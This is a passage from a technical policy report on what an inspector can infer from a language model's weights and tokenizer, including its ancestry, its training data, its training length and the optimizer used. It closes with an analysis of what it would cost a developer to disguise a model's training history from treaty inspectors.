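The researchers ran the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 pairs of related models. For these pairs, the faster tests gave combined p-values below about 10^-308, too small for the computer to represent. The tests detected Llemma's relation to Llama 2 even though its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Among larger models, testing also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests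 did not identify them as related.

Comparing the models' outputs would not have revealed their ancestry. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, makes next-token predictions closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama does.

A positive result is consistent with several histories. Either model could descend from the other, or both could descend from a third. Two runs that started from the same random weights would also count as related, even if neither developer had used the other's work. But a student model trained only on a teacher's outputs counts as independent of its teacher, so the test would miss most of the dependencies that Adhikesaven and colleagues found.

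Shuffling the units of a copied model defeats the exact test. A more robust version compares how units respond to text at two points in each layer. It can still work when the weights have been altered or the architectures differ, but its p-values aren't guaranteed to be exact.

### Signs of a teacher

A student model's behaviour may show signs of its teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied how a student can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer a particular animal, used it to generate lists of numbers, and trained students on those lists. They compared these students with control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

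The result depended heavily on how closely the student and teacher were related. In 97% of runs where both came from the same base model, the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. This happened in 19% of runs where the base models differed in starting weights and data order. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with the same base model and 0.8 with different ones.

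An inspector could treat an odd preference as a clue, but would need to know the teacher's preference beforehand and have suitable control students. The absence of a shared preference would prove very little. Finding one wouldn't prove that the models share an ancestor either, because some transfer occurred in every combination Tang and colleagues tried, including between models with different architectures.

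### When weights contradict the documentation

To separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order, Tang and colleagues needed models that shared one but not the other. PolyPythias, the collection of repeated pretraining runs, appeared to include them at 160 million parameters. Before relying on the labels, they compared the released checkpoints with the original Pythia-160M:

| Runs | According to the documentation | According to the checkpoints |
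|---|---|---|
| Weight-seed 1–3 | New starting weights, same data order as Pythia-160M | Same starting weights and same data order as Pythia-160M |
| Data-seed 1–3 | Same starting weights as Pythia-160M, same data orders as full-seed 1–3 | Same starting weights as Pythia-160M, but data orders that match neither it nor the full-seed runs |
| Full-seed 1–3 | New starting weights and new data orders | New starting weights, as described |

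The weight-seed models began with new random weights. At step 0, their distance from Pythia-160M was about √2 times the size of the weights. Unrelated random weights should be about that far apart, because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the tips of two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. At step 1, however, the weights exactly matched those of Pythia-160M, so something had apparently reset them.

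The finished models could still have come from the original random weights if only the step-1 files were wrong. Tang and colleagues checked this using the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token, plus some spare rows that correspond to no token. Training text never affects the spare rows, but weight decay, a setting that pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step, shrinks them without changing their direction. In all three weight-seed models, the cosine similarity between each spare row at step 1 and the same row at the end of training was above 0.999999997, where 1 means identical direction, so the finished models came from the reset weights.

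An inspector could probably run this check on finished models alone by comparing their spare rows, which should point the same way if both runs started from the same weights. But a developer who knew about the check could overwrite those rows without affecting the model's answers.

Data order required different evidence. A token's row changes noticeably only after the token appears in the training text. Most tokens appear in the first batch, but some rare ones take longer, and the ones still missing depend on which documents came first. Tang and colleagues listed the untouched rows at each early checkpoint and compared runs using Jaccard similarity:

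J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of tokens that the two runs haven't yet seen. If A has 400 tokens, B has 500 and they share 300, J is 300/600, or 0.5. Two runs with the same data order should have a J of 1 at every step.

In a comparison with the actual sequence of text used to train Pythia-160M, the method correctly separated seen from unseen tokens, except between steps 1 and 2 of one weight-seed run, where some updates were too small to change the stored numbers. The comparison also showed that the weight-seed runs used the original data order and that the data-seed runs did not use the orders given in their documentation.

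The weight-seed models should therefore have been near-copies of Pythia-160M, but their first saved update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's. The probable cause is the running averages that the Adam method keeps for each weight. The first step had a learning rate of zero, so it changed no weights but still updated the averages. If the reset replaced the weights but not the averages, the next update would reflect the random weights that had been replaced. Tang and colleagues used this explanation to predict the update for one small part of the network, and their prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the actual update.

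That leftover correction eventually had a large effect. By the last step, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed models, which were trained on the text in a different order. An inspector who measured only the distance between the finished files couldn't have told which runs shared a data order.

This is a clear case of using weights to correct a declaration, and the original error looks like an honest one. But the correction required checkpoints from the first few steps, because nearly every token has appeared by the end of a long run and the embedding table no longer shows which ones came late. The episode therefore supports keeping early checkpoints more than it supports relying on finished weights.

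### Finding data with the same effect

An inspector who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other to find the overall direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this direction to search a public collection of text for documents that would have moved the base model the same way.

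Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). Training on document A would push them by (2, 1), and training on document B by (−1, 2). Multiplying each push by the matching weight change and adding the results gives A a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and B a score of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so A is the better candidate. Morris and colleagues calculated these pushes for the model's last layer and also estimated them at points between the base and final weights, because a document's effect changes as training continues.

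Choosing the documents with the highest scores worked badly because many of them were nearly the same. The final method, SELECT, adds documents one at a time, accounting for those already chosen. The fine-tuned model labels each document, and the researchers then train a new model on the selected set.

They tested SELECT on GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The candidates were 10,000 Wikipedia passages, from which SELECT chose 1,000:

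| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 subjects) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The figures are the new models' accuracy on each task. SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, but less than half on the other two. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict text, SELECT reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

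SELECT found text that teaches a similar skill, but it did not come close to reconstructing the original dataset. None of the Wikipedia passages came from AG News. Their vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85.0%, only slightly higher than the 82.3% for random passages. A measure of the distance in meaning from the real data was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the selected ones, but fell to 0.685 when the researchers replaced a recovered set with real examples. Since the fine-tuned model also labels the passages, some of the new model's skill comes from ordinary distillation.

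The method also depends on having a suitable collection to search. With 100,000 candidates, accuracy on AG News ranged from 36.3% when the candidates were film reviews to 81.8% when they came from AG News itself. The inspector also needs the base model, and Morris and colleagues assume the inspector knows the optimizer and the number of steps.

This is useful when the inspector suspects a particular dataset. SELECT's results improved as the researchers mixed more of the real training data into the candidates, so it might help locate training data that is already public. It couldn't retrieve a secret document that isn't among the candidates.

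Fine-tuning is also an unusually favourable case. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than 1 gigabyte, so the weights could easily hold all of it. In the 8-billion-parameter pretraining example, by contrast, the text contained far more information than the weights could hold.

### Estimating the mixture

A regulator may care less about individual documents than about proportions, such as how much of the data was computer code. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated these proportions for fine-tuned models. It took 15 points on the path between the base and final weights and measured how strongly labelled samples from each category would push the model towards its final weights at each point. Categories that made up more of the fine-tuning data should generally push harder.

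They turned these measurements into proportions using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on other fine-tuned models with known mixtures. In the tests, each network learned from 32 models and then estimated the mixtures of eight others.

If the true proportions are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 45%, 32% and 23%, the errors are 5, 2 and 3 percentage points, for an average of about 0.033. Here are the average errors over four datasets, using whichever way of drawing the path did best:

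| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting samples that seem to have been in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the small network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP with the small network had the lowest average error for both models, but its GPT-2 estimates were still off by an average of about 10 percentage points per category, which would make it hard to enforce a rule that limited some kind of data to 5%. Counting samples was more accurate than any version of WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. This comparison may overstate the counting method's accuracy, because Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best detection accuracy, which an inspector couldn't do without knowing the right answers.

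Replacing the calculated points with real early checkpoints raised the error of the small-network version to 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues think real training paths are noisier than a smooth path between two sets of weights.

An inspector would need the base model and labelled samples from the same source as the training data. The more accurate version of the method also needs fine-tuned models whose data mixtures are known. The tests used clear-cut categories, such as news topics or star ratings, and trained each model on 5,000 examples in a single stage. Nobody knows how well the method would work on a model that had gone through several kinds of later training with dozens of overlapping sources.

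### Clues in the tokenizer

Developers usually publish a model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, along with its weights. Even companies that keep their weights secret often release the tokenizer so that customers can estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can reveal the proportions of languages in the text used to build it.

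Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts and merges the pair that is now most frequent, repeating this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was most common at that step.

Suppose the text was a mixture of English and Python, with a share *a* of English. In sample texts of equal length, pair P occurs 10 times in English and 2 times in Python, while pair Q occurs 4 times in English and 12 in Python. If the tokenizer merged P when Q was also available, then

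10a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 4a + 12(1 − a)

which means that *a* is at least 62.5%. Suppose a later merge chose a pair that occurs 3 times in English and 9 in Python over one that occurs 6 times in English and 2 in Python. By the same reasoning, *a* is at most 70%. Thousands of merges can narrow the range a great deal. Sample texts never match the original exactly, so Hayase and colleagues look for the proportions that violate these inequalities as little as possible.

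The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points on tokenizers the researchers had built from five languages. It was about 1.3 points on tokenizers built from five types of English data, including books, web pages and code, because these types share much of their vocabulary. The method needs sample text for each category that is similar to the original data. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers built from web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Accuracy also fell when the researchers left some of the languages out of the calculation, though the estimates were still much better than guessing.

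Hayase and colleagues then examined commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that languages other than English made up 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's. These are probably the most precise figures anyone has obtained about leading companies' data choices from files those companies released.

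But they describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For the first Llama, the method gives 23% books and 11% web pages, while Meta reported that the model's training data was 4.5% books and 82% text from two web collections. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers also borrow tokenizers. Llama 3's begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so an inspector who analysed the whole list would learn partly about OpenAI's data. The method doesn't measure how much text a model processed, and a developer who wanted to hide its training data could use somebody else's tokenizer.

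A tokenizer can also suggest where to look in the weights. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 without describing their data sources in detail. Their tokenizer includes some Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites as single tokens. Several of these tokens have unusually large values in their embedding rows, whereas weight decay should have shrunk those rows if the tokens had never appeared in training. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer, and both it and the gpt-oss models can translate some of the phrases, which also suggests that the phrases appeared in their training text.

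Some of the phrases also appear on GitHub, in lists of terms for moderators to block, so they don't prove that OpenAI trained its models on adult websites. The models are more likely to recognise phrases that are common on GitHub, but those phrases may be more common everywhere. Large numbers in a phrase's embedding row are weak evidence on their own that it appeared in training, because the models fail to translate many of the phrases whose rows stand out most. Successful translation is better evidence, but it comes from the model's behaviour rather than its weights, and it doesn't show where the developer found the text.

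### Guessing from prior knowledge

Inspectors may increasingly ask AI systems to examine weights, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the system found it in the weights. Suppose someone gives a system GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy that sorts text into four categories, then asks what data the copy was fine-tuned on. The system could sensibly guess AG News without opening either file, because researchers use that dataset so often. SELECT and WARP both include it among their test datasets.

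A fair test would compare the system's answers on real and scrambled weights. If it named the right dataset 70% of the time with the real weights and 65% with the scrambled ones, most of its success would come from prior knowledge of AI research. Testers could also use models fine-tuned on new, unpublished data. This would be closer to a treaty inspector's task, since a developer hiding a dataset is unlikely to have chosen a famous one.

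The finding an inspector could report most confidently is that two models share weights, provided the suspected ancestor is available and nobody has disguised the copy. This result holds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. An inspector could also infer the mix of languages a tokenizer was trained on fairly reliably if the sample text is good, but that only describes the tokenizer. SELECT and WARP recovered data from fine-tuning runs of at most 10,000 examples, on models with no more than 3 billion parameters. Neither has recovered the pretraining data of a large model.

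## What weights reveal about the length and method of training

An inspector who has a dense model's file knows every term in the 6ND rule except the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, lists three 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion, 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. Their training compute therefore ranges from 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A useful method for estimating training length from weights would have to distinguish these models.

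### What training does to a random matrix

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of values into another. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values measure by how much. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, it triples the length of inputs in one direction and leaves inputs at right angles to them the same length. A matrix's spectrum is its full set of singular values. Reordering a network's units doesn't change these spectra, so an inspector can compare two models' spectra without first matching up their units.

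Before training, the weights are random and the spectrum is predictable. For a large matrix with m rows, n columns (n no greater than m) and independent random entries of variance v, the squared singular values divided by m follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Its lower and upper limits are

v(1 − √(n/m))² and v(1 + √(n/m))²

A random matrix with 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 should have singular values between about 0.64 and 1.92. A singular value of 10 would be overwhelming evidence that the matrix is no longer random.

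Training pushes the spectrum away from this distribution because its corrections aren't random. When many corrections push in the same direction, they add up, and the singular value for that direction grows until it is clearly larger than the rest. Trained matrices often develop a heavy tail, in which the density of squared singular values λ falls roughly as λ^(−α). Doubling λ divides the density by 16 if α is 4 but only by 4 if α is 2, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

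This is enough to expose the developer in Shavit's example, who claims that trained weights are only a random starting point. Estimating how long training lasted is much harder.

### Counting fine-tuning images

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) showed that spectra can reveal how many examples a model was fine-tuned on. The paper studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people often fine-tune on a few pictures of one subject. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original matrices unchanged and adds a simple update to each. In the main tests, each update had at most 32 nonzero singular values.

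Updates from smaller datasets had larger singular values, probably because a model overfits a handful of pictures faster. The researchers' method, DSiRe, uses this pattern:

1. Fine-tune reference models from the same base on image sets of known sizes.
2. Calculate the singular values of each layer's update.
3. For each layer of the model under inspection, find the reference model with the most similar values and note its dataset size.
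4. Choose the size that comes up in the most layers.

This simple nearest-neighbour method did far better than guessing:

| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images | 17% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images | 17% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images | 20% |

The options in the last row are much further apart, so the higher accuracy there doesn't mean that DSiRe is more precise for large datasets. Most of the information is in the overall size of the update. The Frobenius norm alone (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) gave accuracies of 65%, 85% and 87%. In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, the same researchers extended the method to other kinds of data and fine-tuning, and to models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

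DSiRe would be hard to apply to pretraining. The inspector needs the base model to isolate the update, and in pretraining the base is a set of random weights that the developer may not have kept. The method also needs reference models. Salama and colleagues used 75 to 90 per test, which is practical for small fine-tuning jobs but not for large pretraining runs.

The number of distinct examples also differs from the amount of training, because a developer can repeat examples. When Salama and colleagues first demonstrated the pattern, they varied the number of images and kept every other setting the same. If those settings included the number of steps, all the models took about the same compute to fine-tune, and the spectra showed only how many images each model was trained on.

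### One norm, two training lengths

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, examined spectra from pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion, 100 billion and 400 billion tokens, using the design of OLMo 2, an openly documented model family. They compared these models with the OLMo team's own model of that size, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the four training runs used between 1.2 × 10^20 and 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

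The weight norms were largest at around 100 billion tokens and smaller in the longer runs. A norm below the peak could therefore come from either a short run or a long one. For example, suppose the norm is 50 after 30 billion tokens, 60 after 100 billion and 50 again after 2 trillion. An inspector who measures 50 can't tell whether the run took 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP or 1.2 × 10^22, which is 67 times as much.

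Borodin and colleagues tested only four training lengths, so the peak could be anywhere between 20 billion and 400 billion tokens. Their sample had only 100 billion tokens, so the 400-billion-token run repeated its text about four times. The norm began to fall at about the point where the text began to repeat, and repetition may be part of the reason.

Other features, such as the spectra of the attention heads, could help resolve the ambiguity. These spectra had a simple heavy tail after 20 billion tokens, but had outliers and several narrow peaks from 100 billion tokens upwards. An inspector who saw the outliers and peaks could rule out the 30-billion-token run in the example with some confidence. But the same pattern appears in models trained on 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown how to read a token count from it.

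An inspector could also train a copy of the model further and see how it changes. Borodin and colleagues did this with 20 billion tokens of mathematics, instructions or ordinary text. The attention heads all changed by similar amounts in the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, but some changed far more than others in the model pretrained on 4 trillion. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this test takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute used in the longest pretraining run. So far it has only separated very short runs from very long ones.

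The further training barely changed the spectra. When the researchers put the original singular values back into a model that had trained on more mathematics, its score on a mathematics test stayed the same. The spectra may have changed so little because the later stage used at most a tenth of the original peak learning rate. If this also happens after short pretraining runs, a developer could pretrain a model on 20 billion tokens, then train it on another 50 billion at a low learning rate, and its spectrum would reflect less than a third of the compute.

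All these results come from one model family and one optimizer, AdamW, a version of Adam. Learning rate and weight decay also affect norms, so an inspector who didn't know those settings would have to consider even more possible training lengths.

### Predicting quality and predicting compute

Heavy tails are better established as a sign of a model's quality. Earlier research found that models with a smaller α tend to perform better, and Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offered a theory of why in October 2026. They derived a score that needs only the weights of the final layer:

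F = (λ/2m) Σ sᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln sᵢ + ½ ln(2π/λ)

Here the sᵢ are the squared singular values, m is the number of outputs and λ is now a setting that controls how strongly the score penalises large weights. A lower score predicts a better model. The first term rises as the weights grow, and the second rises if any singular value gets close to zero, so a good spectrum balances the two. Wilson and colleagues proved that a particular family of heavy-tailed spectra has a best degree of heaviness. In their experiments, language models reached it early in training.

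The theory assumes that the model fits its training data exactly, which large language models generally don't do. The score still tracked accuracy well among Pythia models and among Qwen3.5 models. Strictly, the score can only be used to compare models trained on the same dataset, because some terms in the derivation cancel only in that case.

Even a perfect predictor of quality from weights wouldn't measure training compute. It would correctly rank Minitron 8B above Nemotron-3 8B, although Minitron's final run took about a fortieth of the compute. The Pythia models all trained on about the same number of tokens, so predicting their quality doesn't test whether a method can estimate training length. An inspector can usually measure quality by testing the model anyway, but would then face the same difficulties in inverting a scaling law to estimate compute. A score based on weights would be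 most useful if the developer had trained the model to do badly on tests.

### Marks of the optimizer

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into corrections to the weights, matters for compute estimates because some optimizers need fewer steps than others. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, claim that it reaches the same loss in about half the steps. An inspector who assumed the wrong optimizer could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of two.

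AdamW scales the correction to each weight separately. Muon adjusts the correction to a whole matrix so that its singular values are roughly equal. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 would become three roughly equal values. In an April 2026 lecture at the University of Southern California, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Matthew Finlayson suggested looking for Muon by checking whether a model's singular values vary unusually little.

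Experiments on small language models support this idea. Stable rank, one measure of how even the singular values are, is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. For singular values of 2, 1 and 1, it is 6/4, or 1.5, and for three equal values it is 3. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average stable rank of 66 for GPT-2 pretrained with AdamW and 115 with Muon.

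Three papers report that weights trained with Muon have more even spectra than weights trained with Adam. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found this difference in every type of layer and at every checkpoint of a 124-million-parameter model. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found it in attention weights, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found it in the feed-forward layers of a 160-million-parameter model.

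However, the evenness of a spectrum also changes with training length, so an inspector would have to estimate the optimizer and the length together. Spectra can also fall between the two types. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a path of low-loss models between a GPT-2 trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, and the spectrum changed smoothly along it.

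An inspector might be able to identify a model's pretraining optimizer by fine-tuning copies with different optimizers and comparing how much earlier ability each copy loses. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 lost less, for the same gain on the new task, when they fine-tuned it with the optimizer used for its pretraining. AdamW also gave the best result on Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, but that is only one large model, and the researchers already knew which optimizer Meta had used.

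Even Adam and AdamW, which differ only in how they apply weight decay, can leave different marks on the weights. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights directly. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that this difference affects whether an image classifier develops neural collapse, a highly symmetric arrangement that can appear late in training. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and in a collapsed network the rows add up to zero, as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) do.

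With plain gradient descent, the gradients for the different classes cancel, so weight decay steadily shrinks the sum of the rows towards zero. Adam rescales the gradients, which can stop them from cancelling. For example, gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 add up to zero, but a simplified version of Adam that keeps only their signs turns them into +1, −1 and −1, which don't. Zhao and colleagues proved that in this simplified setting the sum still shrinks to zero with Adam's kind of weight decay, but not with AdamW's.

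More than 3,900 training runs confirmed the pattern. For one network, the measure of the remaining sum was 0.0002 with gradient descent, 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW. An inspector could calculate this measure from the last layer alone, but a high value wouldn't prove that the developer used AdamW, because the collapse also doesn't appear without weight decay. The collapse develops when a classifier has almost no training error left, a stage large language models don't normally reach.

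In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image networks of up to 390,000 weights, then built classifiers to predict their training settings from the weights, including which of three optimizers was used. Finlayson's slides describe optimizer inference as "not yet researched", but this study had examined it in small networks. Most of the evidence of the optimizer was in the bias weights, constants that a layer adds to its results. OLMo 2 has no bias weights, so this evidence wouldn't be available in every language model.

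Nobody seems to have tested whether a large language model's optimizer can be inferred from its weights, although two searches of preprints are not enough to be sure. Such a test could use models whose optimizers are known. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimizers that developers of leading models have disclosed, all of them versions of Adam or Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* names GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as Muon-trained. But these models also differ in design and data, so a classifier might learn to tell companies apart by those differences instead of recognising the optimizer.

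### Estimating compute directly

No published method appears to estimate a model's total pretraining compute from its weights alone, so there is no error rate to report. This conclusion rests on one search of preprints from 2025 onwards, which could have missed earlier or unpublished work.

Papers that estimate compute for many models get their figures from documents. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) combines parameter counts with training details from model descriptions, repositories and papers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, takes other models' compute from public reports and warns that these figures cover different stages of training. For one model, its figure counts 1 trillion tokens from the middle of training but not the earlier pretraining.

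Research on predicting a network's properties from its weights has mostly used models much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter example. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) tracked the training progress of tiny networks by clustering their weights. In *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024), Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth trained their method on collections of networks with up to about 12 million parameters and also applied it to ResNet-101, an image network with about 44 million.

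### A benchmark with known histories

Researchers already build "model zoos", collections of networks with recorded training settings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists several with thousands of small networks each, and *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) includes checkpoints from several stages of training. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025), simple statistics such as the average weight in each layer predicted performance to some extent. Researchers could use a similar collection of language models to test whether training length can be inferred from weights.

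A laboratory could train 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion, 60 billion, 200 billion, 600 billion and 2 trillion tokens, using each combination of two optimizers, two datasets and three random seeds, for a total of 60 models. By the 6ND rule, this would take about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than training Nemotron-3 8B took. The datasets would need to be large enough that none of these runs repeated text. A few extra runs would repeat text to measure the effect.

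Testers would release the histories of 45 models and withhold those of the 15 that shared one combination of optimizer and dataset. Participants would estimate the token count for each of the 15 from its final weights and give a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number. The testers would then withhold a different combination and repeat the exercise. Withholding a whole combination matters because an inspector will seldom have reference models that match a suspect's training recipe.

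Participants would also have to beat an estimate made by inverting a scaling law, which uses only each model's size and loss. Otherwise, their methods would gain nothing from the weights. If their estimates were usually within a factor of two and their uncertainty ranges were reliable, that would show that training length can be usefully estimated from weights, at least for models of that size. The next test set should include models that started from pruned weights or learned from a teacher model, to show whether the method measures the length of the final run, cumulative compute or neither.

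## What it costs to disguise a training history, and what remains visible

Most of the tests of ancestry and training length used models whose developers weren't hiding anything. A dishonest developer could alter a model before handing it over. People who think training leaves usable traces reply that disguising a model takes significant resources and leaves new traces, though this is more true of some disguises than others.

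### Rearranging the weights

Reordering a network's units or rescaling its weights doesn't reduce its abilities and takes only a few operations per weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is less than 10^12 FLOP, a negligible amount of compute.

Rearranging a model's weights can hide where they came from by defeating a test that compares two files number by number, but it leaves the model's behaviour intact. The model still gets the same questions wrong and fails to refuse the same prompts, so Chang and colleagues' matching method should work as well as before. An inspector who estimates compute from the model's size and ability would also get the same answer, so rearrangement can't make a large training run look like a small one.

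### The price of a replacement

To change the model's behaviour as well as its weights, a developer could train a replacement. Suppose it has a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It uses this model to teach a student of the same size, which starts from new random weights and trains on 1 trillion tokens:

- the student's run takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP;
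- the teacher's forward passes take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, as in the earlier distillation example.

The replacement takes a total of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the original run. If chips reach 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and cost $3 an hour (an assumed price), the original took 2.6 million chip-hours and cost $7.8 million. The replacement adds about 230,000 chip-hours and $0.7 million, and a thousand chips could finish it in ten days.

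If a rule limits only final-run compute, the developer can now truthfully declare 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That declaration would be false only under a rule that counts cumulative compute, which is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 16 times as much.

### Whether the replacement would be as good

The 9% figure is for a student trained on 1 trillion tokens, and only testing can show whether that student keeps the original's ability. With the published constants, the Chinchilla law predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model will reach a loss of 1.953 after 1 trillion tokens of ordinary training and 1.857 after 15 trillion. Learning from the teacher would have to make up that difference.

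The closest published experiment is much smaller. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. One of their teachers was the same size but had trained on 300 billion tokens. The students learned from a mixture of the real next token and the teacher's probabilities:

| Measure | Student without a teacher | Student with the teacher | The teacher | Share of the gap closed |
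|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the same kind of text | 12.2 | 11.8 | 10.2 | About a fifth |
| Perplexity on other kinds of text | 15.7 | About 14.5 | 12.8 | About two-fifths |
| Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 40.1% | About 41.8% | 43.2% | Just over half |

The approximate figures come from applying the average percentage improvement to the average score. A model of the same size that trained on 80 billion tokens without a teacher did about as well as the taught student, or slightly better, on all three measures. The teacher therefore helped the student no more than about 30 billion extra tokens of training would have, although the teacher had trained on 250 billion more tokens than the student.

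The replacement in the example would have a harder task than Lu and Liu's student, because it gets a fifteenth of its teacher's tokens and their student got a sixth. Lu and Liu also chose the best mixture separately for each measure, which slightly overstates the student's performance. A stronger teacher might not help much. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved benchmark accuracy by 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

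There seems to be no published test of distillation with a 70-billion-parameter student and 1 trillion tokens, and a model of that size is well outside the range that Busbridge and colleagues tested. But the evidence suggests that a student of the same size as the original, trained with 9% of the original's compute, would be noticeably less capable. Minitron 8B kept most of its teacher's MMLU score with far less training, but it started from the teacher's own weights, so comparing the two models' weights might reveal the connection.

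The developer could train the replacement student for longer. Training on 5 trillion tokens would raise the extra compute to 44% of the original run's, and the student's own run would take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a final-run limit of 10^24 FLOP, a 70-billion-parameter student can train on only about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the limit restricts how much ability the developer can recover through longer training.

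### Would the surcharge deter anybody?

In the earlier deterrence example, an undetected breach was worth $100 million and getting caught cost $400 million. If a disguise were free, the breach would pay whenever the chance of detection was below 20%. Adding $0.7 million for the replacement lowers that limit to 19.9%. For a state that values the breach at $10 billion, the limit stays at about 96%. The added cost is too small to deter either party.

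Lost ability could matter more to a company. If the replacement were worth $75 million instead of $100 million, the limit would fall to about 16%. A company that sells access to its model also can't easily show inspectors one model and sell another, because inspectors could compare the answers customers receive with those from the inspected file. But a state, or a company that uses its model only internally, could show inspectors the replacement and keep using the original, and so lose no ability.

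A requirement to produce training records changes the risk of detection more than the price of the disguise. The developer really did train the replacement model, so its checkpoints are genuine, and an inspector who repeated some segments of the run would confirm the declared compute. Only the claim that no teacher was involved is false. If the student learned from a teacher's probabilities, the inspector would need them to reproduce the run, and they would reveal that a teacher existed. But if the student learned from text that the teacher wrote, the inspector could reproduce every segment exactly without discovering the teacher. Records of how the developer obtained its data would therefore matter as much as checkpoints.

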